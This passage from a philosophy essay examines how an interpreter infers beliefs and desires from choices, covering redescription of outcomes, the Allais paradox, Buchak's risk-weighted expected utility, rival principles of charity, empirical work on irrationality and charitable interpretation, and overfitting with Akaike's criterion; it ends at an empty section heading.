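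The rules give the same result for Maurice as Broome describes him, assuming that it is rational to mind being a coward. They give different results for two other people who make the same three choices. The first has never thought about cowardice, and chose mountaineering over home because he carelessly lost track of what he wanted. The second is superstitious, and thinks it unlucky to stay at home after turning down anything with a long name.

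| Rule | What the interpreter has to know | Maurice | Careless man | Superstitious man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broome | What it is rational to care about | Split home | Split home | Keep home whole |
| Dreier | Which version of home the agent prefers | Split home | Keep home whole | Split home |
| Pettit | Which properties the agent desires or shuns | Split home | Keep home whole | Split home |

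Broome's rule is a form of charity, as Buchak notes, because the interpreter attributes a distinction to the agent only if it would be rational to draw it. The interpreter needs a view about good reasons but doesn't need to know what the agent is thinking. This makes the rule easy to apply, but it also leads to the wrong results in the last two columns. The interpreter can credit the careless man with a scruple he doesn't have, which hides a real mistake, as Dreier objected. The superstitious man does exactly what he wants, yet under the rule he counts as inconsistent. Schwarz objects to this, and would say instead that such a person acts correctly on an irrational desire.

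Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, also find an ambiguity in the rule. They discuss an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a guest takes the middle-sized of three slices of cake, but the smaller of two, because she thinks it rude to take the largest. "Rational to care" might mean only that her choices make sense given her wish to be polite. Or it might mean that politeness is itself justified, in which case the interpreter has to decide whether she had good reason to be polite in that situation.

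Dreier's and Pettit's rules avoid these problems but require evidence about the agent's psychology. Dreier suggests asking people whether they distinguish the outcomes. Baccelli and Mongin accept that this works for slices of cake, but doubt that it works for complicated gambles, where people may not understand the distinction the theorist has in mind. They also doubt that Pettit's rule is separate from Dreier's, since the properties someone desires are her reasons for the preferences Dreier asks about.

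The difference still matters in practice to an interpreter, because the same property can appear in more than one choice. If Maurice wants to avoid cowardice, he should also be inclined to choose a cold swim or a difficult conversation over staying at home. The interpreter can check these predictions, whereas a bare preference for one version of home over the other implies nothing about swimming. By looking for properties, the interpreter can therefore redescribe outcomes and still make predictions.

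Baccelli and Mongin would choose Dreier's rule if they had to choose one, and fall back on Broome's when evidence about the agent is unavailable or unnecessary. That seems sensible, because it makes charity a default assumption that the interpreter should drop if he learns that the man was careless.

### The Allais choices

Maurice's case is easy because his reasons are familiar. A harder case comes from the French economist Maurice Allais, who published it in 1953. Imagine a draw from 100 numbered tickets, with these prizes:

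| Gamble | Tickets 1–10 | Ticket 11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5 million | $0 | $0 |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| C | $5 million | $0 | $1 million |
| D | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

A person first chooses between A and B, and then between C and D. Buchak writes in *Risk and Tradeoffs* that most people prefer A to B and D to C. They prefer A because its prize is much bigger than B's and the chances of winning are nearly the same. They prefer D because it guarantees a million dollars, and they don't want to risk ending up with nothing. Allais did not think these people were making a mistake. Mongin (2019) emphasises in *The Allais paradox* that Allais offered the case as an argument about how "the rational man" would choose.

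No utility function over money fits this pattern. Let $0 have utility 0, and write *a* for the utility of $1 million and *b* for the utility of $5 million. Anyone who maximises expected utility and prefers A to B must have

0.10*b* > 0.11*a*.

If she also prefers D to C, then *a* > 0.89*a* + 0.10*b*, and subtracting 0.89*a* from both sides gives

0.11*a* > 0.10*b*.

These two inequalities contradict each other, whatever *a* and *b* are.

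The table shows where the conflict comes from. On tickets 1 to 11, A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D. On the other 89 tickets, A and B both pay nothing, and C and D both pay a million. Savage's axioms include the sure-thing principle, which requires her to ignore any part of the draw where her options pay the same. If she ignores those 89 tickets, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D.

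### Regret or caution

An interpreter who wants to keep expected utility can redescribe what happens on ticket 11. Someone who chose C and drew that ticket would get nothing and also regret passing up a certain million. Suppose this outcome has a utility of −*k*, while getting nothing from A still has a utility of 0. Then the agent prefers D to C whenever *k* is greater than 10*b* − 11*a*.

This can always be made to work, but sometimes only by assuming a great deal of regret. If $5 million is worth twice as much to her as $1 million, *k* must be more than 9*a*. The regret must then be over nine times as bad as winning a million dollars is good, because it occurs on only one ticket in a hundred. If $5 million is worth 1.2 times as much as $1 million, *k* only has to be more than *a*. An interpreter should look for signs of a strong fear of regret in her other choices before attributing it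 to her.

Baccelli and Mongin object that this redescription adds regret only where it is useful. Someone who chose D and drew ticket 5 would also have something to regret, because C would have paid her $5 million. They apply theories in which people compare what they got with what the other option would have paid on the same ticket. On tickets 1 to 10, a person who chose B or D got $1 million instead of $5 million. On ticket 11, a person who chose A or C got nothing instead of $1 million. On the other tickets, nobody has anything to regret. The regrets are therefore the same in both choices and can't explain why she would choose differently.

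Disappointment works better. A disappointed person compares what she got with what the same gamble might have paid on other tickets. C pays $1.39 million on average and A pays $0.5 million, so getting nothing is more disappointing from C. Baccelli and Mongin show that a simple model of this kind produces the Allais pattern. But in this model, how bad it is to draw ticket 11 depends on what tickets 12 to 100 pay, so the model violates the sure-thing principle that redescription was meant to save. The violation matters less to an interpreter, who can accept that people dislike being disappointed, than to someone asking whether the principle holds as a rule for choosing between sums of money.

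Buchak's repair changes how the agent combines the outcomes, not the outcomes themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates what this is meant to capture with two people. One loves coffee but can't tolerate more than one cup. The other enjoys each of the first several cups equally, but would give up a guaranteed cup only for a chance of something very good. Both prefer one cup for certain to a coin toss for two cups or none. An expected utility theorist has to explain both choices by saying that the second cup is worth less than the first, which is false of the person who enjoys them equally.

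In Buchak's theory, risk-weighted expected utility, an agent has a risk function *r* as well as credences and utilities. If a gamble gives the better of two outcomes with probability *p*, its value is

*u*(worse) + *r*(*p*) × [*u*(better) − *u*(worse)].

For more outcomes, list them from the worst, *x*₁, to the best, *x*ₙ, and let *p*ᵢ be the probability of getting *x*ᵢ or something better. The value is then

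*u*(*x*₁) + *r*(*p*₂)[*u*(*x*₂) − *u*(*x*₁)] + … + *r*(*p*ₙ)[*u*(*x*ₙ) − *u*(*x*ₙ₋₁)].

The agent starts from the least she could get and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a risk function *r*(*p*), where *p* is her chance of getting at least that much. The function has *r*(0) = 0 and *r*(1) = 1, and never falls as *p* rises. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*² and each dollar is worth the same to her, a coin toss for $100 or nothing is worth only $25.

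With *r*(*p*) = *p*², the Allais gambles have these values:

- A: 0.01*b*
- B: 0.0121*a*
- C: 0.9801*a* + 0.01(*b* − *a*)
- D: *a*

She prefers A to B if *b* is more than 1.21*a*, and D to C if *b* is less than 2.99*a*. So the common pattern fits if, for example, $5 million is worth twice as much to her as $1 million. It doesn't fit if $5 million is worth five times as much, so with this risk function she must also care less about each further million. Whatever the utilities, the pattern requires *r*(0.11) − *r*(0.10) to be less than 1 − *r*(0.99). That is, an extra percentage point of chance has to count for more when it makes a prize certain than when it raises the chance from 10 to 11 per cent.

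An advantage of this repair is that one risk function applies to all of a person's gambles, so an interpreter who has estimated it can predict her other choices. A regret added to one outcome of one gamble doesn't help predict them. Buchak has also proved a representation theorem that derives a single set of credences, a single risk function, and utilities that are unique apart from the choice of scale. The theorem requires credences that add up to 1, so it is consistent with the earlier example, in which an interpreter couldn't tell whether a woman doubted that it would rain or was wary of gambling on it. Her credences there would have to be 0.5 in rain and about 0.87 in dry weather.

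Buchak has another reason not to explain all caution by the shape of the utility function. The economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that explaining caution this way has absurd consequences when the stakes rise. Suppose someone maximises expected utility, values each extra dollar no more than the last, and would turn down a coin toss between losing $100 and gaining $110 however rich she was. Then she must also turn down a coin toss between losing $1,000 and gaining any sum, however large.

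### Is caution a kind of desire?

In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), Buchak argued that redescribing outcomes cannot replace a risk function. If theorists may divide outcomes without limit, almost any beliefs and desires will fit the agent's choices. But if they restrict the divisions enough to prevent this, they cannot assign consistent utilities to the remaining outcomes.

Pettigrew (2015), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, replied that expected utility theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory allows. The method, which the blog post also sets out, is to assign utilities to pairs made up of an outcome and the gamble that produced it, such as "$5 million from C". To stop the utilities from varying freely, Pettigrew calculates each one by taking the utility of getting the same prize for certain and multiplying it by

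[*r*(chance of this prize or better) − *r*(chance of something better)] / (chance of this prize).

For gamble C, with *r*(*p*) = *p*², the multipliers are 0.10 for $5 million, 1.09 for $1 million and 1.99 for $0. If the prizes have utilities of 2, 1 and 0 when they are certain, their new utilities are 0.20, 1.09 and 0. The expected utility of C is then 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.89 × 1.09 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.9901, which is also its value in Buchak's theory. The two theories give every other gamble the same value too, so no choice could be evidence for one over the other.

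Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, concedes that Pettigrew's method is consistent and avoids the unlimited multiplication of beliefs and desires. The new objection is that the resulting utilities don't represent anything recognisable as desire. Buchak uses a different gamble to show this, but C illustrates it well. Since the zero of the original scale is arbitrary, we can add 10 to all the original utilities or subtract 2 from them without changing any preference. Here is what happens to the new utilities:

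| Prize from C | Original scale | After adding 10 | After subtracting 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0 |
| $1 million | 1.09 | 11.99 | −1.09 |
| $0 | 0 | 19.90 | −3.98 |

The best outcome of C is $1 million in the first column, $0 in the second and $5 million in the third. If there is a fact about which of these the person would most like to get from C, Pettigrew's utilities don't reflect it. Buchak's explanation is that the utilities mix how much the person wants each prize with how the person feels about risk.

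Pettigrew's post argues that utilities can depend on the act as well as the outcome. Buchak had argued that decision theory is about choosing means to ends, so utilities should attach only to ends. Pettigrew answers with an example based on Bernard Williams's work. A person may reasonably think it worse to kill someone herself than for someone else to kill that person. She starts with how bad the death is in itself and adjusts for how it came about, and Pettigrew thinks a cautious gambler does the same with money.

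The example shows that people can care about how an outcome comes about, but it doesn't justify the numbers in the table. Someone who thinks a death is worse if she does the killing will think so wherever the zero of the scale is. An interpreter can therefore use Pettigrew's method to calculate what a person will choose, but shouldn't infer her desires from the results. Elliott's test for whether two theories describe the same mind supports this conclusion. $5 million has a single utility in Buchak's theory, but its utility in Pettigrew's depends on the gamble, so the utilities can't be translated one number at a time.

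Schwarz nevertheless prefers Pettigrew's version, because it treats an attraction to risk as a desire rather than a third kind of attitude alongside belief and desire. An attraction to risk could be a desire even if these particular utilities misrepresent it. If a person chooses D, her choices between the gambles don't show whether she wants certainty for its own sake, as Maurice wants not to be a coward, or gives more weight to the worst that could happen when she pursues the money.

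## Choosing a standard of charity

When a person's choices fit several interpretations, an interpreter can pick the one that makes the person seem most reasonable. This requires a standard for what counts as reasonable, and philosophers have proposed at least five.

A man leaves home under a clear sky, carrying an umbrella. The night before, he heard a radio station that is usually right forecast rain for the afternoon. This time the station is wrong, and the day stays dry. At least four interpretations fit what he did:

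| Interpretation | What he believes | What he wants |
|---|---|---|
| He trusts the forecast | It will rain this afternoon | To stay dry |
| He wants shade | It will be sunny all day | To keep the sun off his head |
| He is superstitious | It will stay dry only if he carries an umbrella | Dry weather |
| He is absent-minded | It will be sunny all day | To have both hands free, though he picked up the umbrella out of habit |

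### Five standards applied to the umbrella

One standard of charity is that reasonable people believe what is true. The phrase "principle of charity" comes from the philosopher Neil Wilson, who used it in 1959 for a rule about names. Siantonas (2023) retells Wilson's example in *Knowledge and Content*, where Charles makes five statements about someone he calls Caesar. Four are true of Julius Caesar, including that he conquered Gaul, but the fifth is that he married Boudica. Wilson's interpreter takes the name to refer to whoever makes the most of these statements true, and so concludes that Charles is talking about Julius Caesar and is wrong about the marriage.

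Davidson applied the same idea to whole languages. If Kurt says "Es regnet" when it is raining around him and at no other time, the interpreter should take the sentence to be true when it is raining, because that makes Kurt right as often as possible.

If a man took an umbrella out in the morning and no rain fell, an interpreter who simply attributed as many true beliefs as possible would have to deny that the man expected rain. He would say instead that the man wanted shade or was absent-minded. But what the man believed in the morning can't depend on the afternoon's weather.

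Davidson did not want results like this. He soon wrote of optimising agreement instead of maximising it, and he allowed for errors that an interpreter can understand. As Siantonas explains, one of Davidson's reasons for charity was that a person can be wrong about one thing only if she is right about many others. Someone who says there is milk in the fridge may be mistaken, but unless she believes that fridges are cold and that milk should stay cold, an interpreter has little reason to think she is talking about milk or a fridge. Likewise, the man can wrongly expect rain only if he knows roughly what rain is. This argument supports attributing mostly true beliefs, but it doesn't settle which false ones the interpreter should allow.

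The philosopher Colin McGinn pressed the objection with the example of a brain in a vat, whose experiences come from electrodes. A certain electrode is active whenever the brain seems to see something round and red, though no such thing is there. An interpreter using Davidson's method would take the brain's sentence about a round red thing to be a true report about the electrode. McGinn thought it much more plausible that the brain is wrong about nearly everything.

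A second answer is that reasonable people have attitudes that fit together. An interpreter who maximises coherence checks that the man's beliefs are consistent and that his actions serve his desires. This interpreter can reject the absent-minded interpretation, but has no reason to favour the interpretation that he trusts the forecast over the one that he is superstitious, since both make carrying the umbrella sensible.

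The philosopher Robert Williams gives a more extreme example of the same problem. Lucy, who is in Leeds, signs a contract for a house she has viewed in York. Presumably she believes the house is still there and wants to own it. But an interpreter could also say that she believes nothing exists beyond what she can currently see, hear or affect, and that a house will be there when she arrives on Tuesday. These beliefs would be consistent, and signing would still be a good way to get a bed for Tuesday night.

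Richard Grandy's principle of humanity, proposed in 1973, says that an interpreter should attribute to people what he would believe and want in their place. Grandy thought the main purpose of interpretation was to predict behaviour, and that an interpreter's own mind is his best model of other people. In his example, Paul arrives at a party, looks at a man drinking a martini and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The man isn't a philosopher, but there is one drinking a martini out of sight in the garden. An interpreter who tried to make Paul's statement true would take him to mean the man in the garden. Grandy's interpreter takes Paul to mean the man in front of him and to be mistaken, because in Paul's place none of us would have had any thoughts about a stranger we couldn't see.

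Most people who had heard the forecast would expect rain, so Grandy's rule gives the natural interpretation of the man with the umbrella. The rule's weakness is that its result depends on the interpreter. An interpreter who never trusts forecasts, or who is superstitious about umbrellas himself, would reach a different conclusion by following the same rule. This matters little for everyday prediction, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants charity to explain what makes an interpretation correct.

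Timothy Williamson holds that an interpreter should attribute as much knowledge as possible to the agent. The man can't know that it will rain, because it won't. He can't know that it will stay dry either, because after a forecast of rain he would be right only by luck. He does know that the station predicted rain and that an umbrella would keep him dry. An interpreter who follows Williamson will attribute these two beliefs to the man, and may add that he thinks rain is likely without being sure.

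The advantage of maximising knowledge is clearest when someone is thinking about a particular person. In a case Siantonas discusses, Sarah remembers an acquaintance with red hair who was always talking about his squash team, and wonders how he is doing. Only Robbie fits the description. If she were thinking of Bob, a red-haired stranger in a café across the road, it would still be rational for her to trust her memory, but she couldn't know anything about Bob's hair, because she has never seen him. An interpreter who maximises knowledge therefore has a reason to say she is wondering about Robbie.

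However, an interpreter who counts only what someone knows on a particular day gets no credit for attributing a good habit that happened to fail. Siantonas proposes attributing the habits of thought that tend to produce knowledge. A traveller who relies on the station's timetable boards will usually learn more about the trains than one who eavesdrops on the staff, even if the boards are sometimes wrong. Trusting a reliable forecaster is likewise a good way to learn about the weather, so the interpreter can say that the man expected rain.

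Williams himself proposes a standard he calls substantive rationality, which tells the interpreter to interpret a person as being as justified, moral and prudent as possible. Someone who checks a sports website might want to know the football scores, or might want anteaters to belch and believe that checking the site will make them do it. Either interpretation would make the visit sensible, but the person's experience supports only the belief that the site reports the scores. The man with the umbrella likewise had good evidence that it would rain and none that umbrellas prevent rain. He also had no good reason to expect sunshine, so the interpreter can reject the idea that he wanted shade.

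The moral part of this standard is harder to accept. Suppose the man walks to work with a neighbour, and nothing he has done shows whether he carries the umbrella for himself or in case she needs it. An interpreter who makes him as moral as possible will attribute the kinder motive, which seems a poor way to find out what he wants. Interpreters who disagree about morality, or about what counts as good evidence, would also disagree about him. Williams accepts that his theory is incomplete without a full account of justified belief. To interpret Lucy correctly, for example, that account must imply that it would be irrational for her even to suspend judgement about whether the house in York exists.

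### Lewis's weaker demand

Elliott argues that Lewis required only "near-enough rationality", on which the correct interpretation makes a person more rational than irrational but leaves room for error. The commonsense psychology that defines the roles of belief and desire includes the fact that people make mistakes, so the interpretation that matches it best will include some mistakes too. Lewis is often credited with a standard like Williams's, on which the correct interpretation makes a person as rational as possible, but according to Elliott he never said this and warned against making people out to be too rational.

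Lewis used two kinds of principle to choose an interpretation. His principles of fit connect a person's attitudes to evidence as well as to behaviour. In a simplified version, an interpreter describes a person's state of mind with credences *P* and basic utilities *U*. He may do so only if two conditions hold for any evidence *e* that the person might receive:

- The person would move to a state with the same basic utilities and with credences *P*(X | *e*), which are the old credences in each proposition X on the assumption that *e* is true.
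- In that new state, the person would do whatever has the highest expected utility according to those credences and utilities.

Suppose carrying an umbrella lowers the man's utility by 1 and getting soaked lowers it by 5. His credence in rain is 0.6 given a wet forecast and 0.1 given a dry one. After a wet forecast, his expected loss without the umbrella is 0.6 × 5 = 3, so he takes it. After a dry forecast, it would be 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so he would leave it at home. If he wanted shade, he would do the opposite. If he were superstitious or acting from habit, he would take the umbrella whatever the forecast. All four interpretations fit what he did this morning, but Lewis's interpreter is also allowed to know what he would have done on other evidence, and the interpretations don't all imply the same thing about that.

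For this reason, Elliott rejects a common picture of Lewis's theory, in which charity and rationalisation are scored separately and then combined. On that picture, charity measures how well a person's beliefs match the evidence he received, and rationalisation measures how well his attitudes explain what he did. Neither takes into account how he would have behaved if the evidence had been different. Yet a man can be afraid of clowns all his life without meeting one, and part of what makes his fear real is that he would run away if he did.

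Lewis's principles of humanity limit what an interpreter may attribute to a person, mainly to choose between interpretations that fit the behaviour equally well. They rule out bizarre basic desires, such as wanting a saucer of mud for its own sake. They also limit which hypotheses the interpreter may take the person to find plausible before seeing any evidence, which counts against the superstitious interpretation. They exclude gerrymandered contents too, a restriction Lewis tied to naturalness. Unlike Grandy's principle of the same name, they don't require the interpreter to imagine himself in the person's place.

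These limits apply to people in general, but some individuals are exceptions. On Lewis's considered view, an interpreter should work out what a type of internal state usually does in people, then attribute the corresponding attitude to anyone in that state. Karl might want to be famous even if nothing in his own behaviour suggests it, because he is in the state that usually makes people seek fame. Lewis can therefore allow for someone far less rational than most people, but only an interpreter who could identify such internal states could recognise Karl's desire.

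Lewis never said how closely a state has to match its role, and Elliott thinks he would have considered it fruitless to try. That is reasonable for someone asking what beliefs and desires are, but it is less helpful to an interpreter who has to decide which of a particular person's choices were mistakes.

### Finding the closest consistent person

Buchak proposes a more definite procedure, which is to infer a person's desires from the closest consistent set of preferences, as in the earlier example of the oversleeping runner. "Closest" has three possible meanings, and they can lead to very different conclusions about the same person.

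Suppose the man hears a forecast each morning and adopts it as his credence in rain. Carrying the umbrella still costs him 1 unit, but the interpreter doesn't know the cost of a soaking, *w*. If he were consistent, he would always take the umbrella when the chance of rain was above 1/*w* and never take it when the chance was below that. In fact he takes it when the forecast is 10, 30, 70 or 90 per cent, and leaves it when the forecast is 50 per cent. If he thought about it calmly, he would approve of taking it whenever rain was at least as likely as not. But he tells his friends that he takes it only when rain is almost certain.

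| | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Cost of a soaking, *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What he does | Take | Take | Leave | Take | Take | No value fits |
| Fewest changes to his preferences | Take | Take | Take | Take | Take | More than 10 |
| Values he would endorse with a clear head | Leave | Leave | Take | Take | Take | Between 2 and 3.3 |
| Best agreement with what he says | Leave | Leave | Leave | Leave | Take | Between 1.1 and 1.4 |

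An interpreter who counts changes needs to know only what the man chose, but the result depends on which choices the interpreter includes. Suppose the interpreter had recorded forecasts of 30, 45, 50, 55 and 70 per cent, and the man had left the umbrella at home for the middle three. The smallest change would then be to have him leave it at home at 30 per cent too, which would put *w* between 1.4 and 1.8, although the man could be the same in both cases.

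The other two measures require evidence about his mind. The values he would endorse when thinking clearly seem to be the best guide to what he wants, but the interpreter has to decide when he is thinking clearly. His remarks to his friends are easier to observe, but he may be trying to sound tough. I would not treat any of these measures as correct in every case, and Buchak does not choose between them.

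If no consistent set of preferences is close to a person's own, Buchak's interpreter concludes that the person is unintelligible and isn't acting intentionally. The interpreter also can't recognise when an intelligible person's desires conflict. Because he always infers desires from a consistent set of preferences, he can say only that the person failed to act on those desires.

Suppose the man takes his umbrella in all weathers when he is with his mother and refuses to carry it in any weather when he is with his friends, and each time he sincerely thinks that this is what he wants in general. Buchak considers three ways to interpret such a person:

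- He has one consistent set of desires and sometimes fails to act on it. Buchak finds this the least plausible option.
- Some of his choices have special authority. Many philosophers measure credences by small bets, for example, but it is harder to say which choices should have this authority for desires.
- He is of two minds, with one consistent counterpart for when he is with his mother and another for when he is with his friends.

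The last option preserves the conflict, but Buchak allows it only where a natural division separates the two groups of choices. Without that condition, an interpreter could explain any inconsistency by adding another mind, and would learn as little as from splitting outcomes without limit.

### When people make mistakes

All these methods assume that people are fairly rational to begin with. Thagard and Nisbett (1983), in *Rationality and Charity*, argue that this is something to find out by observation. They distinguish five strengths of charity:

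1. Don't assume in advance that people are irrational.
2. Don't start with any preference for the view that they are irrational.
3. Don't call them irrational without an account, supported by evidence, of what they are doing instead.
4. Call them irrational only if the evidence is overwhelming.
5. Never call them irrational.

Thagard and Nisbett support the third standard and reject the fourth and fifth. Their main evidence comes from experiments on statistical reasoning. In one, Kahneman and Tversky asked about two hospitals, one averaging 15 births a day and the other 45. People said that unusual proportions of boys were no more likely at the smaller hospital. In fact, if boys and girls are equally likely, more than 60 per cent of the babies will be boys on about 15 per cent of days with 15 births and about 7 per cent of days with 45.

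In another experiment, people predicted equally high grades for a student with a very good sense of humour and for one with very high intelligence test scores. In a third, people who read about a particularly squalid case of a person on welfare came to think worse of welfare recipients in general. The effect was just as large when the experimenters had told them the case was highly untypical.

The philosopher Elliott Sober argued that it is still simpler to assume that people reason correctly and that something occasionally interferes. Linguists similarly treat a speaker's slips as failures to apply a grammar she knows. L. Jonathan Cohen made a related argument, adding that theories of good reasoning are themselves based on people's intuitions. Thagard and Nisbett reply that errors this regular would require a long list of interferences. They also note that nearly everyone learns the grammar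 of their own language, whereas students differ widely in how well they reason about statistics and improve with training. Standards of reasoning have also improved greatly in the past 400 years, which is hard to explain if untrained intuition was already correct.

This reply is convincing for statistics, but Thagard and Nisbett concede that the case for charity is stronger when an interpreter is explaining choices. A choice can have so many possible beliefs and desires behind it that one of them may well justify it. Even so, they object when someone defends subjects' poor bets in experiments by claiming, without separate evidence, that the subjects were trying to amuse themselves or protect their self-esteem. The same rule would apply to the man with the umbrella. An interpreter could call him absent-minded given separate evidence, for example that his umbrella hangs with his keys and he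 picks up both every morning without looking.

A defender of charity might answer that an interpreter can't make sense of irrational people at all. Stephen Stich, whom Thagard and Nisbett quote, holds that we can easily understand errors we can imagine making ourselves, and that only errors we can't imagine making undermine talk of beliefs and desires. The wrong answer to the hospital question is an error of the first kind, since many readers will have been tempted by it. Thagard and Nisbett go further and argue that we can understand people who contradict themselves. Hegel, for example, wrote that a moving thing is both here and not here at the same moment. He meant to challenge the principle of contradiction, so a translator who removed the contradiction would misrepresent him.

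These examples count against the strongest versions of charity but not the weaker ones. To discover that people were wrong about the hospitals, the psychologists had to assume that those people understood the question and knew what hospitals and babies were, much as Davidson argued. Lewis expected ordinary errors, and Grandy's interpreter can attribute to others any error he would have made himself. Even Williams can say that the most rational interpretation of someone who keeps giving the wrong answer still includes a mistake. His view faces a harder problem when an interpreter could remove the mistake by inventing a desire, such as a wish to lose bets for fun. Maximising rationality would then favour inventing the desire, unless the desire were itself unreasonable.

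Jackman (2003), in *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief*, defends charity differently. Alvin Goldman and other critics treat it as a description of how people guess what others believe, and object that we often attribute false or inconsistent beliefs without difficulty. Jackman replies that Wilson was explaining what determines the meaning of a speaker's words. On Jackman's version, the correct meanings are those that make the speaker's commitments true as far as possible, with more weight on the ones she would be most reluctant to give up. If a hiker suddenly meets a bear, this principle helps determine what she means by "bear" but implies nothing about what she believes or wants at that moment. The reply protects Wilson's principle from the experiments, but makes it much less useful for inferring preferences.

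Strong charity also has trouble with motivated irrationality, in which people believe or do something unreasonable because of what they want. A man who has planned a picnic might ignore every forecast of rain because he can't bear to cancel. An interpreter who insisted that he was reasonable would have to say that he had good evidence of sunshine, or that he didn't mind getting wet. Ogien (2002) argues in *Soyons charitables, mais pas trop !* that anyone who thinks motivated irrationality is possible has to reject strong versions of charity.

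An interpreter can allow for such cases by requiring only that most of a person's thinking be reasonable. Thagard and Nisbett suggest that people store beliefs in partly separate systems, so a contradiction in one need not spread to the others. The man with the picnic could then reason badly about Saturday's weather and well about everything else. Ogien's second objection applies to weak charity too. Charity can exclude unreasonable interpretations, but it can't decide between two reasonable ones. If the man might be carrying the umbrella for himself or for his neighbour, an interpreter who requires only reasonable attitudes has no grounds for choosing.

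### Experiments on charitable interpretation

In *An Epistemic Principle of Charity in Informal Argument Evaluation*, Madsen, Oaksford and colleagues (2024) tested the separate question of whether people actually interpret one another charitably, which they believe no one had tested before. They started from Thagard and Nisbett's third level and reasoned that people who follow it should expect others to draw the same conclusions from the same information unless there is a reason to think otherwise.

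The first study used answers from 232 people recruited online. Each person read six short dialogues containing questionable arguments, such as that a policy must be safe because no study has found any harm. Each then read four dialogues in which a friend or an enemy, who was either a doctor or a musician, recommended an invented medical product. One group rated how convinced they were themselves, from 0 to 100, while the other rated how convinced a character in the dialogue should be.

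The averages were almost identical. For the questionable arguments, people gave 46.13 for themselves and 47.00 for the character. For the recommendations, they gave 49.01 and 48.07. The researchers also calculated Bayes factors to compare the hypothesis that the groups differed very little, if at all, with the hypothesis that they differed more. The data were about 27 times as probable under the first hypothesis for the arguments, and about 23 times as probable for the recommendations.

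This is good evidence that people judge an argument by the same standard whoever hears it. It is weaker evidence that they expect others to meet that standard, because participants were asked how convinced the character *should* be. Someone could answer 47 and still expect the character to be far too gullible. The paper describes its statistical tests as paired even though different people answered the two versions, so the exact Bayes factors deserve some caution.

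In the second study, Madsen and colleagues asked 100 British participants to judge what other people would actually think. Participants first rated the expertise and trustworthiness of two politicians, Rishi Sunak and Keir Starmer, and then gave the ratings they thought a staunch supporter of each would give. Finally, they read that the politician had backed a new economic policy, and rated how appropriate the policy seemed to them and how appropriate it would seem to the supporter. The researchers compared these answers with the predictions of a Bayesian model, which calculates how much an endorsement should change someone's mind given how expert and trustworthy they think its source is.

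| Whose view | Expertise | Trustworthiness | Model's prediction for the policy | Participants' rating of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants on Sunak | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Sunak's supporters, as participants imagined them | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Participants on Starmer | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Starmer's supporters, as participants imagined them | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

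The model's predictions were a little low in every row, but they were no worse for the imagined supporters than for the participants themselves. Madsen and colleagues conclude that people expect others to start from different opinions and then reason in much the same way. This expectation is closer to Grandy's principle than to maximising true belief, since the participants attributed opinions they didn't share. But four averages aren't enough to show that anyone was reasoning in a Bayesian way. Participants might have assumed that people like policies from politicians they admire.

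The researchers warn that the participants had little background information and nothing at stake, so the results may not apply to ordinary life. Both studies also concerned beliefs. Neither asked participants to infer what someone wanted from their behaviour, a task that requires an interpreter to decide between an unusual desire and a mistake.

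## Telling a preference from a mistake without overfitting

An interpreter can nearly always explain an odd choice by attributing an extra desire to the agent, and often just as well by attributing an error. Statisticians face a similar problem when they decide how closely a curve should follow the measurements. Their methods can help an interpreter decide when an extra desire is worth adding, but are less useful for deciding whether the choice was a mistake.

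### Fitting a curve too closely

Suppose the neighbour of the woman who sometimes oversleeps notes her longest run in each of five weeks: 3, 5, 4, 7 and 6 kilometres. The best-fitting straight line rises by 0.8 kilometres a week and predicts 7.4 kilometres for the sixth week. A curve can fit more closely. For any *n* points measured at different times, some polynomial of degree *n* − 1 or less goes through all of them. An equation with powers up to the fourth therefore matches all five weeks exactly, but it predicts a longest run of minus 22 kilometres in the sixth week.

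This is overfitting, because the curve follows the accidents of each week, such as a cold or a wrong turn, as closely as it follows her general improvement. *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom* (Williamson, 2023) describes what happens if a scientist draws a new curve through all the points after each failed prediction. The equation gets longer every time and the curve usually gains more humps and dips, so the scientist never settles on the right answer.

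Williamson adds that too much flexibility hides errors in the data. If the neighbour had written 70 kilometres instead of 7, the point would lie far from the line and he would check his notes. A curve that goes through every point would go through that one too, so he would have no reason to suspect it. Similarly, a neighbour who can find a reason for every missed run will also find one for a run he wrongly recorded as missed because she left by the back door and he didn't see her.

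### Akaike's criterion

In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike published a way to decide how much flexibility is worth having. Let *k* be the number of parameters in a model, meaning the numbers that a statistician adjusts to fit the data, and let *L* be the probability of the observed data when those numbers have their best-fitting values. Akaike's criterion is

AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*,

where ln is the natural logarithm and a lower score is better. Extra parameters usually make the data more probable, which lowers the second term, but each one adds 2 to the first.

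Suppose a model has the right form and only its parameters are unknown. The best-fitting values partly fit accidents in the old data, so with plenty of data their ln *L* is about *k*/2 higher on average than that of the true values. On an equally large set of new data, their ln *L* is about *k*/2 lower on average than that of the true values. The fit to the old data therefore overstates the fit to new data by about *k*, which is the penalty Akaike subtracts.

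Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober brought this result into philosophy in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories …* (1994). They argued that data can help a scientist choose what form a curve should take, because (ln *L* − *k*) divided by the number of observations estimates how accurately a fitted model will predict new data from the same source. A scientist can then prefer a simpler model because it should predict better, without assuming that the world is simple. Forster and Sober were opposing the traditional view that data can't guide this choice, so scientists have to rely on prior probabilities, background theory or a taste for simplicity.

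### The runner's hundred mornings

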